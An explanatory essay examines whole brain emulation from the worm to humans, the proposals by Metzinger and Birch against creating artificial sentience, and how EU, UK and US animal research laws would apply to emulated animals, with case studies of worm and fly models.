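# Brain emulation from fish to humans: where rules against artificial sentience would stop it

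## Brain emulation, the sequence of animals, and rules against artificial sentience

Whole brain emulation aims to build a computer model that does what a brain does by reproducing the brain's inner workings. Some of its supporters hope eventually to run a human brain in software. They expect to emulate animals first, starting with a worm of about 300 neurons and moving up through flies, fish, mice and monkeys.

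Meanwhile, philosophers have proposed rules against creating artificial sentience, meaning machines or software with experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse can feel pain. If a faithful software copy of its brain could too, such a rule would forbid the copy, and perhaps earlier copies of simpler animals' brains. Which animal's emulation would be the first forbidden depends partly on the rule's wording and partly on whether an emulated brain can feel.

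### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biological detail.

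Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the author's brain. An emulation of the author would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

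A program can show the outward signs of pain without containing anything like the process that produces pain in an animal. An emulation aims to copy that process, so the difference matters for any rule about sentience. In practice the difference is one of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change with experience. They use these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation", the minimum a model needs to count as an emulation. A model that qualifies may still predict the real animal badly. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

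None of the existing models that were scored did well on every measure. A legislature that wanted to forbid "emulating" an animal would have to choose its own cut-off for what counts as emulation, and a strict cut-off would leave all of these models legal.

### How researchers go about it

In the first of the work's three parts, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. The usual large-scale method uses a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium rises inside an active cell. Electrodes are faster but reach far fewer cells. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see which cells drive others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best figures were about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in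 the worm.

The next step is to map the brain's wiring, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. The cost per neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The map shows where the connections are but much less about how strong they are.

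The last step is to run the model. Modellers choose equations for the neurons. These equations range from simple ones, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, to detailed ones that describe the ion channels in its membrane. Modellers adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces the recordings, then test it on recordings they held back. They can also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body (embodiment) and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

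The Alignment Forum's *Whole Brain Emulation* page traces Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which people in the field call the roadmap, to a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed the milestones ahead and avoided social consequences and philosophy. The roadmap divided brain emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model.

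The 2025 report treats recording living brain activity as equally important to mapping the brain's wiring. A wiring map alone has not been enough to emulate the worm. Biologists published the map in 1986, but almost four decades later no model had reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour.

The 2025 report also proposes using small animals to learn how to model mammals. Researchers do not expect to record every neuron in a mouse or a human in the foreseeable future, though they may well manage to map every one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to collect wiring, activity and molecular detail from the same individual worms, flies and larval zebrafish, learn from these how to predict what a neuron does from its structure, and apply that knowledge to mammals. A rule that stopped work on the fly and the fish would prevent those two emulations and also remove the data from which researchers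 hope to learn how to model larger animals. The report leaves ethics and consciousness aside, much as the workshop did.

The table lists the animals in order of neuron count. The entries for connectomes and models come from Zanichelli and colleagues and are current to September 2025. Their report does not cover monkeys, which the rhesus macaque represents in the table.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Connectome | Models |
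|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Complete, with about ten datasets | Brain and body together reproduce zigzag crawling |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Images of the whole brain; proofreading under way | Models of single circuits, such as eye control; some with bodies |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | under 0.1 mm³ | Complete for the female brain and the male central nervous system | Whole-brain models predict circuit activity in feeding and grooming |
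| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | about 90,000 mm³ | No complete map | No whole brain emulation |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.4 million mm³ | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, mostly without proofreading | Feasibility runs near human scale with simplified neurons |

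Neuron counts rise very unevenly along the sequence. The fly and the larval fish have almost the same number, while the mouse has about five hundred times as many.

### Which animals might feel

A rule against artificial sentience needs a way to decide what is sentient, but experts disagree about theories of consciousness and about which animals are sentient. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has made the most developed attempt to set policy despite this disagreement. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature can be sentient by this definition without being clever or able to reflect on itself.

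Since nobody can settle which beings are sentient, Birch (2025) suggests in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* asking whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, rather than whether it is sentient.

A system is a *sentience candidate* if it meets two conditions. First, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system. Second, the evidence must be rich enough for people to identify the risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A system we know almost nothing about fails the second condition, however worrying it may be.

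An *investigation priority* is not a sentience candidate, but further study could plausibly make it one, and human activity already affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were a candidate.

Birch counts adult insects and all adult vertebrates, including mice, monkeys and zebrafish, as sentience candidates. Nematode worms such as *C. elegans* are an investigation priority. Larval zebrafish have no settled place, because Birch thinks further work on vertebrates should concentrate on their larval and juvenile stages, so an adult fly has a firmer claim to precautions under this scheme than a larval fish.

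### The proposed rules

The strictest well-known proposal comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on any research that aims to create "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience on artificial hardware, or that knowingly risks creating it, even indirectly.

Metzinger argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Artificial suffering might come in enormous quantities and prove impossible to reverse, which he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies across different kinds of hardware, and he thinks it unethical to run risks of this size that we can't calculate. Anyone who accepts this argument should also support research that reduces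 our ignorance. Depending on what that research finds, the ban could end before 2050 or continue after it.

The ban covers all conscious experience, including painless experience. Metzinger holds that suffering also requires a conscious model of oneself, so a simple emulated animal might have experiences without being able to suffer, and the ban would still cover it.

Birch objects that the word "knowingly" excuses nearly everyone, because most AI researchers do not believe they are risking the creation of sentience. He adds that people can be reckless without knowing it, like a drunk driver who thinks he is driving well. The objection is fair, but the word excuses fewer people in brain emulation than in any other field. Researchers who set out to copy a fly's brain neuron by neuron, when there is published evidence that flies may feel, can hardly claim that they never considered the possibility.

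*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the ban is unsound in its present form because Metzinger's argument for it commits a category error. This objection seems harder to apply to a copy of an animal's brain than to a chatbot, since the original animal undoubtedly belongs to the category of things that can suffer.

One version of the ban that Birch considers would cover every kind of work with a clear path to a sentience candidate. This would include neuron-by-neuron emulation of the nervous system of any biological sentience candidate, artificial evolution of virtual nervous systems, and deliberate attempts to build what a computational theory of consciousness describes. Read literally, this version would make the fly the first animal that researchers could not legally emulate, while emulating the worm would remain legal because the worm is only an investigation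 priority.

Birch admits that such a ban would be odd, because it would cover very simple systems but not the large language models that people argue about. Extending it to language models would cover virtually the whole AI industry, which has a great deal of money at stake. Birch notes that emulated animals have little obvious commercial value, so work on them seems to be the easiest to ban and to have the fewest powerful defenders.

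Birch himself prefers a milder approach, which starts from the *run-ahead principle*. Under this principle, regulation of sentient AI should at any given time go further than current technology alone would justify, because it should also account for where the technology could credibly go. A regulator who followed it would write rules about mouse emulations before anyone had completed one.

The main instrument is a licence. Companies would need one if they were trying to create artificial sentience candidates, or if their work carried even a small risk of doing so. To get it they would sign up to a code of good practice and, where none existed, pay for someone to write one. Birch tentatively suggests that the code should require:

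- a written case for the work, which an independent panel would assess
- immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals
- openness about how many candidates a project produces, and of what type

The proposal refers to companies, which suits the AI industry. But much brain modelling happens in academic laboratories, so a licence meant to cover emulated animals would have to apply to universities too.

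Rules could also ban artificial sentience outright, with no end date and no licences. Birch ends the book by wondering whether the only way to resist exploiting artificial sentient beings is never to build them, but hopes there is a way to live alongside them.

Metzinger and Birch offer these rules as proposals for debate. In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have passed a different kind of law, which denies legal personhood to AI. Such laws determine whether a machine can own property or bring a lawsuit. They don't stop a laboratory from creating a sentient machine, and if anything they remove one way of protecting it afterwards.

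### From the animal to its copy

Any rule that stops an emulated mouse because mice can suffer relies on a step from the animal to the software. The best-known version of that step belongs to Anders Sandberg, co-author of the roadmap. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls it the principle of analogy. As BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports, Sandberg would have us suppose that a copy may share the original's mental properties, and treat the copy on that footing. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives Sandberg's example: if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated one. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

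1. The living animal has mental properties, such as the capacity for pain, that make some ways of treating it wrong.
2. The emulation reproduces the causal workings of that animal's brain.
3. The emulation could therefore have the same mental properties, unless there is good reason to think it lacks them.
4. Where it could have them, we should act as though it does.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which rests on a judgement that needless kindness to software is a smaller mistake than cruelty to something that feels.

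Birch reaches a similar place but asks for more along the way:

1. The living animal is a sentience candidate, partly because of how it behaves.
2. A complete neuron-by-neuron emulation, moving around a virtual environment or a real one in a robot body, shows the same behavioural profile.
3. It is a realistic possibility that whatever is enough to recreate the behaviour is enough to recreate sentience.
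4. The emulation is therefore a sentience candidate as well, and we should be willing to take precautions.

The two versions differ on unfinished work, such as a complete model of a fly's brain that runs on a server without a body and produces no behaviour. Sandberg's principle seems to apply as soon as the model runs. Birch's argument does not yet apply, since there is no behavioural profile to compare. The ban that Birch sketches would still apply, because it covers the research even before there are results. The run-ahead principle explains the mismatch, but a laboratory would want to know which test it had to meet.

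Under both versions, any uncertainty about the animal's sentience also applies to its emulation. A perfect copy of the worm would be an investigation priority, like the worm itself. Equal treatment also protects a copy only as well as the law protects the original, so an emulated rat would have no protection where laboratory rats have none. Birch makes this objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protections as other sentient beings.

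Emulations are easier to judge than other AI in one respect. Language models learn from human writing, so they can reproduce persuasive signs of feeling without having the feelings. Birch thinks that neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals do not have this problem at all, and that we should take their behaviour at face value. This is a little too generous to the models that researchers actually build. The makers of BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, used optimisation to find synaptic properties that reproduced the recorded activity. Such tuning is not meant to deceive, but a model tuned until it moves like a fly is weaker evidence of feeling than one that moves like a fly because of its wiring alone.

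The main objection concerns Birch's third premise. Sentience might depend on processes at a smaller scale than a model must include to get the behaviour right. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports a version from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in which consciousness may need specific neural hardware, so a conscious copy would have to reproduce detail below the level of the neuron. If that is correct, an emulated mouse could flinch from a harmful stimulus and learn to avoid it without feeling anything.

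Birch grants that this is conceivable but replies that "we should not run that risk". He argues that a realistic possibility of sentience is enough to call for precautions, and that the objection does not make sentience unlikely enough to ignore. He does not try to show that the objection is false.

Evidence from the worm also gives Birch's argument some support. To steer towards a smell, the worm relies on a single neuron that tracks the head's position in one part of its axon and the odour's strength in another, then combines the two. A model that treats each neuron as a point would miss this and presumably steer badly. The more such cases biologists find, the more fine detail a model will need just to behave correctly, and the less detail will remain that could matter for sentience but not for behaviour, though some might always remain.

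The reply seems sufficient to justify requiring a licence or review by an ethics panel, since either would do little harm if the emulation turned out to feel nothing. It is weaker support for a ban, which by Birch's own account could sacrifice a good deal of knowledge about living nervous systems and the chance to replace some experiments on real animals.

### Where to put the line

Even if the argument is accepted, a rule needs a tripwire, a condition fixed in advance that triggers the ban, the licence requirement or the review. The obvious choice is a *species line*, which depends on the species whose brain is being emulated. Under Birch's classification, the line would fall between the worm and the adult fly, while the larval zebrafish could not be placed without more evidence.

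A *scale threshold* is based on the number of neurons, synapses or computing operations. Numbers are easier to write into a law, but a rule that counted neurons would treat a fly and a larval zebrafish almost identically, and Birch warns against using brain size as a guide to sentience at all.

The remaining option is to base the line on *fidelity*, meaning how closely the model matches the biological brain in its wiring, cell types, chemistry, learning and dynamics.

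These lines can give very different results for the same model. The feasibility runs near human scale contain billions of neurons in a very simplified form. BAAIWorm contains only 136 neurons, but it divides each one into compartments less than two micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. A scale threshold would stop the feasibility runs but allow BAAIWorm, while a fidelity threshold might well do the opposite.

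## Where animal research law draws its lines

A legislature that wanted to regulate emulated animals by species would probably start from the laws on experiments with living animals. These laws already protect some species and not others, and laboratories have followed them for decades. None of the four main sets of rules in Europe and the United States covers software, but their definitions show where the line would fall if lawmakers extended them to emulations.

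### Four definitions of a protected animal

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. It includes larvae once they feed independently, and mammalian foetuses in the last third of their development. It also covers younger animals if the laboratory intends to let them live past these points and the experiment is likely to make them suffer later.

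The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* draws nearly the same line. It protects any living vertebrate "other than man" and any living cephalopod. Mammals, birds and reptiles gain protection two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation, and fish and amphibians gain it once they can feed independently.

The United States has two overlapping systems. The Animal Welfare Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture adds. It excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research. The Public Health Service policy covers any live vertebrate, but only in work that Public Health Service agencies conduct or support, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Animal Welfare Requirements*. Under older NIH guidance, the policy includes larval fish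 and covers egg-laying species only after they hatch. A company that pays for its own mouse experiments can therefore fall outside both systems.

Recent amendments have not changed these definitions. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists a single amending act since November 2018, which updated the rules on housing and killing for a few groups, including zebrafish and cephalopods. EU member states had to apply the new rules from 4 December 2026. The Commission can revise the technical annexes containing these rules by itself, but it cannot change which animals the directive covers.

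In the United States, NIH's *Laws and Regulations* page, updated in April 2026, still describes a policy for live vertebrates. Congress encouraged NIH in a 2026 spending law to add cephalopods, and Senator Booker's office (2026) urged the agency's director in a letter of 1 September to do so quickly. The *Cold-blooded Animal Research and Exhibition Act* (2025), a bill introduced in Congress that April, would bring fish, reptiles, amphibians and cephalopods under the Animal Welfare Act but keep the exclusion of laboratory mice.

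The table applies each definition to the animals that researchers hope to emulate, as if an emulation counted as the animal it copies.

| Animal | EU directive | UK Act | US Animal Welfare Act | US Public Health Service policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No | No | No | No |
| Larval zebrafish | Yes, once it feeds independently | Yes, once it can feed independently | No | Yes, after hatching |
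| Adult fruit fly | No | No | No | No |
| Laboratory mouse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rhesus macaque | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **First animal covered** | **Larval zebrafish** | **Larval zebrafish** | **Rhesus macaque** | **Larval zebrafish** |

Three of the four would cover the larval zebrafish but not the adult fly, although Birch's scheme gives a stronger case for precautions with the fly. A laboratory could run a complete fly emulation without approval but would need approval to emulate a fish.

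The Animal Welfare Act has a stranger gap, because it would let researchers freely emulate the mouse, the clearest early case for a sentience rule. Birch reports having met very few people who can sustain a doubt that all mammals are sentient, yet the Act would first apply at the monkey. If the 2025 bill became law, the Act would cover the fish and the monkey but still not the mouse.

The European and British definitions also exclude humans, who are covered by other laws. Rules for brain emulation that copied these definitions literally would apply to emulations of every other vertebrate but not to emulations of humans.

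### Permission with conditions

A law can cover an animal without forbidding experiments on it. Britain has used licences since the Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876, which Replacing Animal Research's *Legislation & Regulation* describes as the first law of its kind in the world. That Act allowed painful experiments for purposes such as advancing physiological knowledge or saving life. Britain now requires separate licences for the person, the project and the place, according to the University of Nottingham's *Animal Research at Nottingham*. American institutions that want Public Health Service money must file an assurance that they will follow the Service's policy, and their own committee must approve the work. Without both, they can't charge the animal work to an NIH grant.

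Harm-benefit review is central to the European and British systems. The reviewer estimates how much the animals will suffer and what people, animals or the environment stand to gain, then judges whether the gain justifies the suffering. Neither system supplies a formula for weighing the two. The Animal Legal & Historical Center notes that every project under the British Act must go through this analysis.

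To make the harm side easier to compare, the European Union sorts procedures into four severity classes:

- *Non-recovery* procedures take place entirely under general anaesthesia, and the animal never wakes.
- *Mild* procedures cause at most short-term mild pain or distress, such as a brief painful stimulus that the animal can avoid.
- *Moderate* procedures cause short-term moderate pain or long-lasting mild pain. An example is a stimulus the animal tries and fails to escape, with moderate distress.
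- *Severe* procedures cause severe pain or long-lasting moderate pain. Inescapable electric shock is one of the listed examples.

Even severe procedures can be authorised. The directive prohibits a procedure outright only when it involves severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. A member state can provisionally set that ban aside for exceptional scientific reasons, subject to review at EU level. The ban on using great apes also has an exception.

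Animal research law is therefore much closer to Birch's licensing scheme than to Metzinger's moratorium. Anyone who wants to ban emulated mice has to explain why they should get stricter protection than living mice, which researchers may hurt if they have a good enough reason. Birch would have citizens' panels test proposed precautions for consistency, among other things, and banning emulated mice while allowing experiments that hurt living ones looks inconsistent. Metzinger's supporters can reply that a mistake about software could be far larger, because nobody can make a million copies of a living mouse overnight.

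### An emulated mouse in a pain study

Suppose the EU changed its directive only by defining "animal" to include emulated animals, and a laboratory had a complete mouse emulation in a virtual body. Its researchers want to know why pain sometimes persists after a nerve injury, so they plan to damage a nerve in the model, apply heat to one paw over several simulated weeks and record every neuron.

The laboratory first has to decide whether the study is a "procedure". Under the European Union's definition, a procedure is any scientific use of an animal that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that caused by inserting a needle in line with good veterinary practice. The study clearly qualifies if an emulated mouse can feel. The laboratory could not avoid the definition by pointing to the lack of proof that it can, because the definition requires only that the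 use *may* cause pain and covers uses with unknown outcomes.

Just starting the emulation might also qualify, because the definition includes actions liable to result in the birth of an animal in a painful condition. That provision makes sense for mice with genetic disorders, and the first runs of a new emulation might well go wrong in a comparable way.

The study must also have a permitted purpose, and basic research qualifies. The laboratory must then show that no satisfactory method would avoid using an animal. It must also choose, from the procedures likely to give satisfactory results, those that use the fewest animals, with the lowest capacity for pain. A reviewer could fairly ask why the study needs a whole mouse when a model of the spinal cord alone, or an emulated fish, might do. That question is awkward for researchers who want a complete model.

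The application must include an estimate of the number of animals, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a laboratory that runs one saved mouse emulation a thousand times has used one animal or a thousand. The directive's rule on reuse generally excludes animals that have been through a severe procedure and requires a full return to health. Reloading the saved file meets the health requirement because it removes every trace of the earlier experiment. Counting each run as a separate animal seems better, since each run could involve its own pain.

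The proposed severity class would probably be "severe", because the study involves weeks of at least moderate pain. However, an emulation running at ten times biological speed would go through three weeks of experience in about two days of laboratory time. There is no reason for the directive to distinguish laboratory time from the animal's own time, but the animal's own time is presumably what matters to its welfare.

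The laboratory must also plan for pain relief. It could argue that relief during the heat tests would defeat their purpose, and the directive lets reviewers consider that argument. It could not use that argument for the nerve damage if the injury were serious and might cause severe pain, because the directive always requires anaesthesia for such procedures. The emulation would need enough chemistry for an anaesthetic to work, or some other way to suppress the relevant activity. The directive also forbids drugs that stop an animal from showing pain unless the animal also gets adequate pain relief. The software equivalent would be disconnecting the virtual muscles so that the mouse could not flinch.

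The reviewer then weighs harm against benefit, which are hard to separate in this case. The more accurately the emulation reproduces how pain works in a mouse, the more valuable the study is, but also the stronger the reason to think the emulation feels pain. The laboratory might reply that feeling depends on some fine biological detail that the model omits. That could be true, but the omission would also give the reviewer some reason to doubt the results.

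Other requirements would need rewriting for software. The housing standards cover conditions such as temperature and ventilation. The killing rules require staff to confirm death by signs that software will never show, such as the end of circulation or the onset of rigor mortis. The Commission could amend the annexes containing these rules without new legislation. The requirement for a veterinarian is already somewhat flexible, because a "suitably qualified expert" can take the role.

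If European rules applied unchanged to mouse emulation, the authority would normally have 40 working days to decide on a study. An approval could last up to five years, the public would get an anonymous summary, and a study classed as severe would face a second assessment afterwards. The rules ban severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, but this ban might rarely apply because someone can nearly always pause or stop a program. A well-run laboratory would therefore probably get permission for some version of the study. The rules would require paperwork and limit cruelty, but mouse emulation would continue.

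### Why the lines fall where they do

Some parts of the template rest on scientific evidence about suffering, such as the European Union's inclusion of cephalopods and late mammalian foetuses. But the EU's reasons for restricting research on monkeys include their genetic closeness to humans, their social skills and the fact that their use is "of the greatest concern to the public". It also cites public concern as a reason for allowing laboratories to rehome dogs and cats. A virtual mouse, or a fly brain on a server, is unlikely to attract that kind of concern.

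Cost and lobbying had more to do with how American law treats mice. Government regulations already excluded laboratory rats, mice and birds before Congress did (Federal Register, 1999). Leary (2017), writing for an anti-vivisection group, recounts what followed. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) settled with a foundation that promotes alternatives to animal testing, and agreed to begin writing rules that would include the three groups. A biomedical research association tried to overturn the agreement and failed in September 2001. In May 2002 an amendment put the exclusion into the Animal Welfare Act itself, and the USDA later changed its regulations to match.

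In the same 2002 law, Congress ordered a study of what including rats, mice and birds would mean. The instructions, preserved in the U.S. Code, cover how many institutions use these animals, how much extra regulation would cost, how to reduce that cost and how much more money inspectors would need, but not whether the animals can suffer.

Chomanski considers extending the Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals but fears that some would be excluded, as mice bred for research are now. He adds that some scholars say the authorities under-enforce the Act even for the animals it covers. Since emulated animals can't complain or hire a lawyer, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages. This would encourage people to look for abuse, but he admits it would also give them a reason to hope that abuse occurs.

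The laws also assume a living body. Under the UK Parliament's Act, an animal counts as alive until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. A mouse therefore loses protection when researchers destroy its brain to map it, before its emulation exists, and the emulation falls outside the definition because it has no circulation. British ministers can extend the Act to more invertebrates, such as living flies, by order rather than through a new Act of Parliament. That power covers only animals, so protecting an emulated fly would require new legislation.

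Existing animal research law protects the animals that supply data for an emulation, but it does not cover running the model. In the EU, recording from a live mouse or a zebrafish larva that feeds independently can require authorisation. Killing an animal solely for its tissue is not a "procedure" under EU law, although rules on breeding and humane killing still apply.

### An imperfect line that inspectors can use

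Still, lawmakers could reasonably adopt the vertebrate line. An inspector can find out which species supplied a brain scan but can't measure whether the resulting program feels anything. Ethics committees already know how to review work on vertebrates. Under a rule based directly on sentience, any laboratory could hire an expert to argue that its model wasn't sentient, and the dispute might never be settled. Although the vertebrate line is rough, people could follow it, so it could prevent more suffering than an accurate rule that nobody can apply.

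How far this reasoning goes depends on how bad the errors are. It doesn't justify the Animal Welfare Act's line, which is just as familiar and easy to check but leaves out an animal whose capacity for pain hardly anyone disputes. The vertebrate line's main error is over the fly, about which experts still disagree. Enforcement would also be harder than the comparison with live animals suggests. The EU requires inspectors to visit at least a third of animal users each year, and they know which buildings to visit, whereas an emulation can run on rented computers in another country.

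A law on emulations could limit the damage by copying the British power to add invertebrates. It could begin with vertebrates and let a minister add other animals by order as the evidence improved. On Birch's account, ministers would already have grounds to add the adult fly.

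## Worm and fly: have existing models already crossed a line?

People already run models of the worm's and the fly's nervous systems, some of them on home computers. These models show what the proposed rules would cover today.

### Why the worm was hard

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the worm *C. elegans* cell by cell. The worm looked like an ideal first animal because an adult has only about a thousand body cells and biologists already had its wiring diagram. Volunteers built a body out of particles in a simulated fluid and, separately, neuron models at several levels of detail. The body could soon wriggle forward, but only because programmers sent a ready-made wave of contractions down its muscles, and getting the neurons to produce that wave was much harder.

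The wiring diagram leaves out the strength of synapses and often doesn't show whether they excite or inhibit the next neuron. It also doesn't show the separate calculations inside single cells, such as the steering neuron described earlier. Worm neurons also influence each other through chemicals that drift between cells not joined by a synapse. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) cite recordings in which the worm's wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity spreads.

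Later models got further by filling the gaps with assumptions and fitted values. Boyle, Berri and Cohen (2012), in *Gait modulation in C. elegans*, joined a very simple circuit to a simulated body that fed information about its stretching back to the circuit. The same circuit swam in thin fluid and crawled in thick fluid, so the body and its surroundings helped produce the movement. The more detailed BAAIWorm steers its body towards an attractant, but living worms also lay eggs, look for mates and learn to avoid bacteria that make them ill.

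### A fly brain built from its wiring

The fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring diagram has been more useful to modellers. One reason is that software can now predict from electron microscope images which neurotransmitter a fly neuron uses, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

Shiu's team turned the map of the female fly's brain into a working model using one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron, the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron. Incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage leaks away again, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Two equations describe this:

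*du/dt* = (*g* − *u*) / *T*

*dg/dt* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *u* is the neuron's voltage above its resting level and *g* is the input it has received from other neurons. *T* (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage responds and leaks, and *τ* (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. When *u* reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, and *u* drops to zero and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a short delay, *g* in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, or drops by that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

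A single spike arriving through ten excitatory synapses raises *g* by 2.75 millivolts, but *g* fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.4 millivolts. By this arithmetic, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

All 127,400 neurons in the model have identical settings, and almost every number comes from earlier fly research. The team fitted only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

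The fitted constant can't explain the model's later successes. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded to sugar in only one of 100 runs, compared with every run using the real wiring. They also stimulated 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, both in the model and, using light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. A model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 92 of the 106, so the ten hits are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

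One prediction contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a class of taste neurons responding to weak salt helped attract flies to it. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, and when the team activated them in live flies, fewer flies stuck out the proboscis for weak sugar water. To test grooming, the team activated 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model, which correctly identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal cleaning.

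Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment. The figure falls to 84% without the screen of 106 types, most of which had no effect.

The model leaves out a great deal, including neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. It treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory ones. Every neuron is silent until someone stimulates the network, so inhibition often has nothing to act on. Each experiment consisted of 30 runs of one simulated second each.

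### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, gave this model a body. Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal". Andregg added that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give the fly a rich environment.

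The company's technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. Software reads a handful of output neurons. Two control steering, one controls forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
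4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these signals into movements of the body's 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon Systems' model uses only a few such signals, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. A separate model of the fly's visual system also feeds into the brain, but Eon calls the visual model's activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Nothing that happens to the virtual fly changes its neural connections, so it can't learn, and it has almost nothing corresponding to hunger or arousal.

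Critics concentrated on the fourth step. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command such as "forward" into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain and the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls this a puppet effect. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants modellers to check whether the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing anything.

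Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suspects that any random network might make this body walk. Another team soon got a model of a worm's nervous system to drive a fly's body. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and would prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

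The critics are right about the word "upload". Andregg also credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", which matches the score of the earlier model without a body. If the figure comes from that model, it measures the accuracy of predictions about neurons and feeding reflexes and can't show how well the embodied fly behaves. Still, the brain model does determine when the fly grooms or eats, and its wiring has passed real tests, though the video adds very little to that evidence.

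### The male fly and the hobbyists

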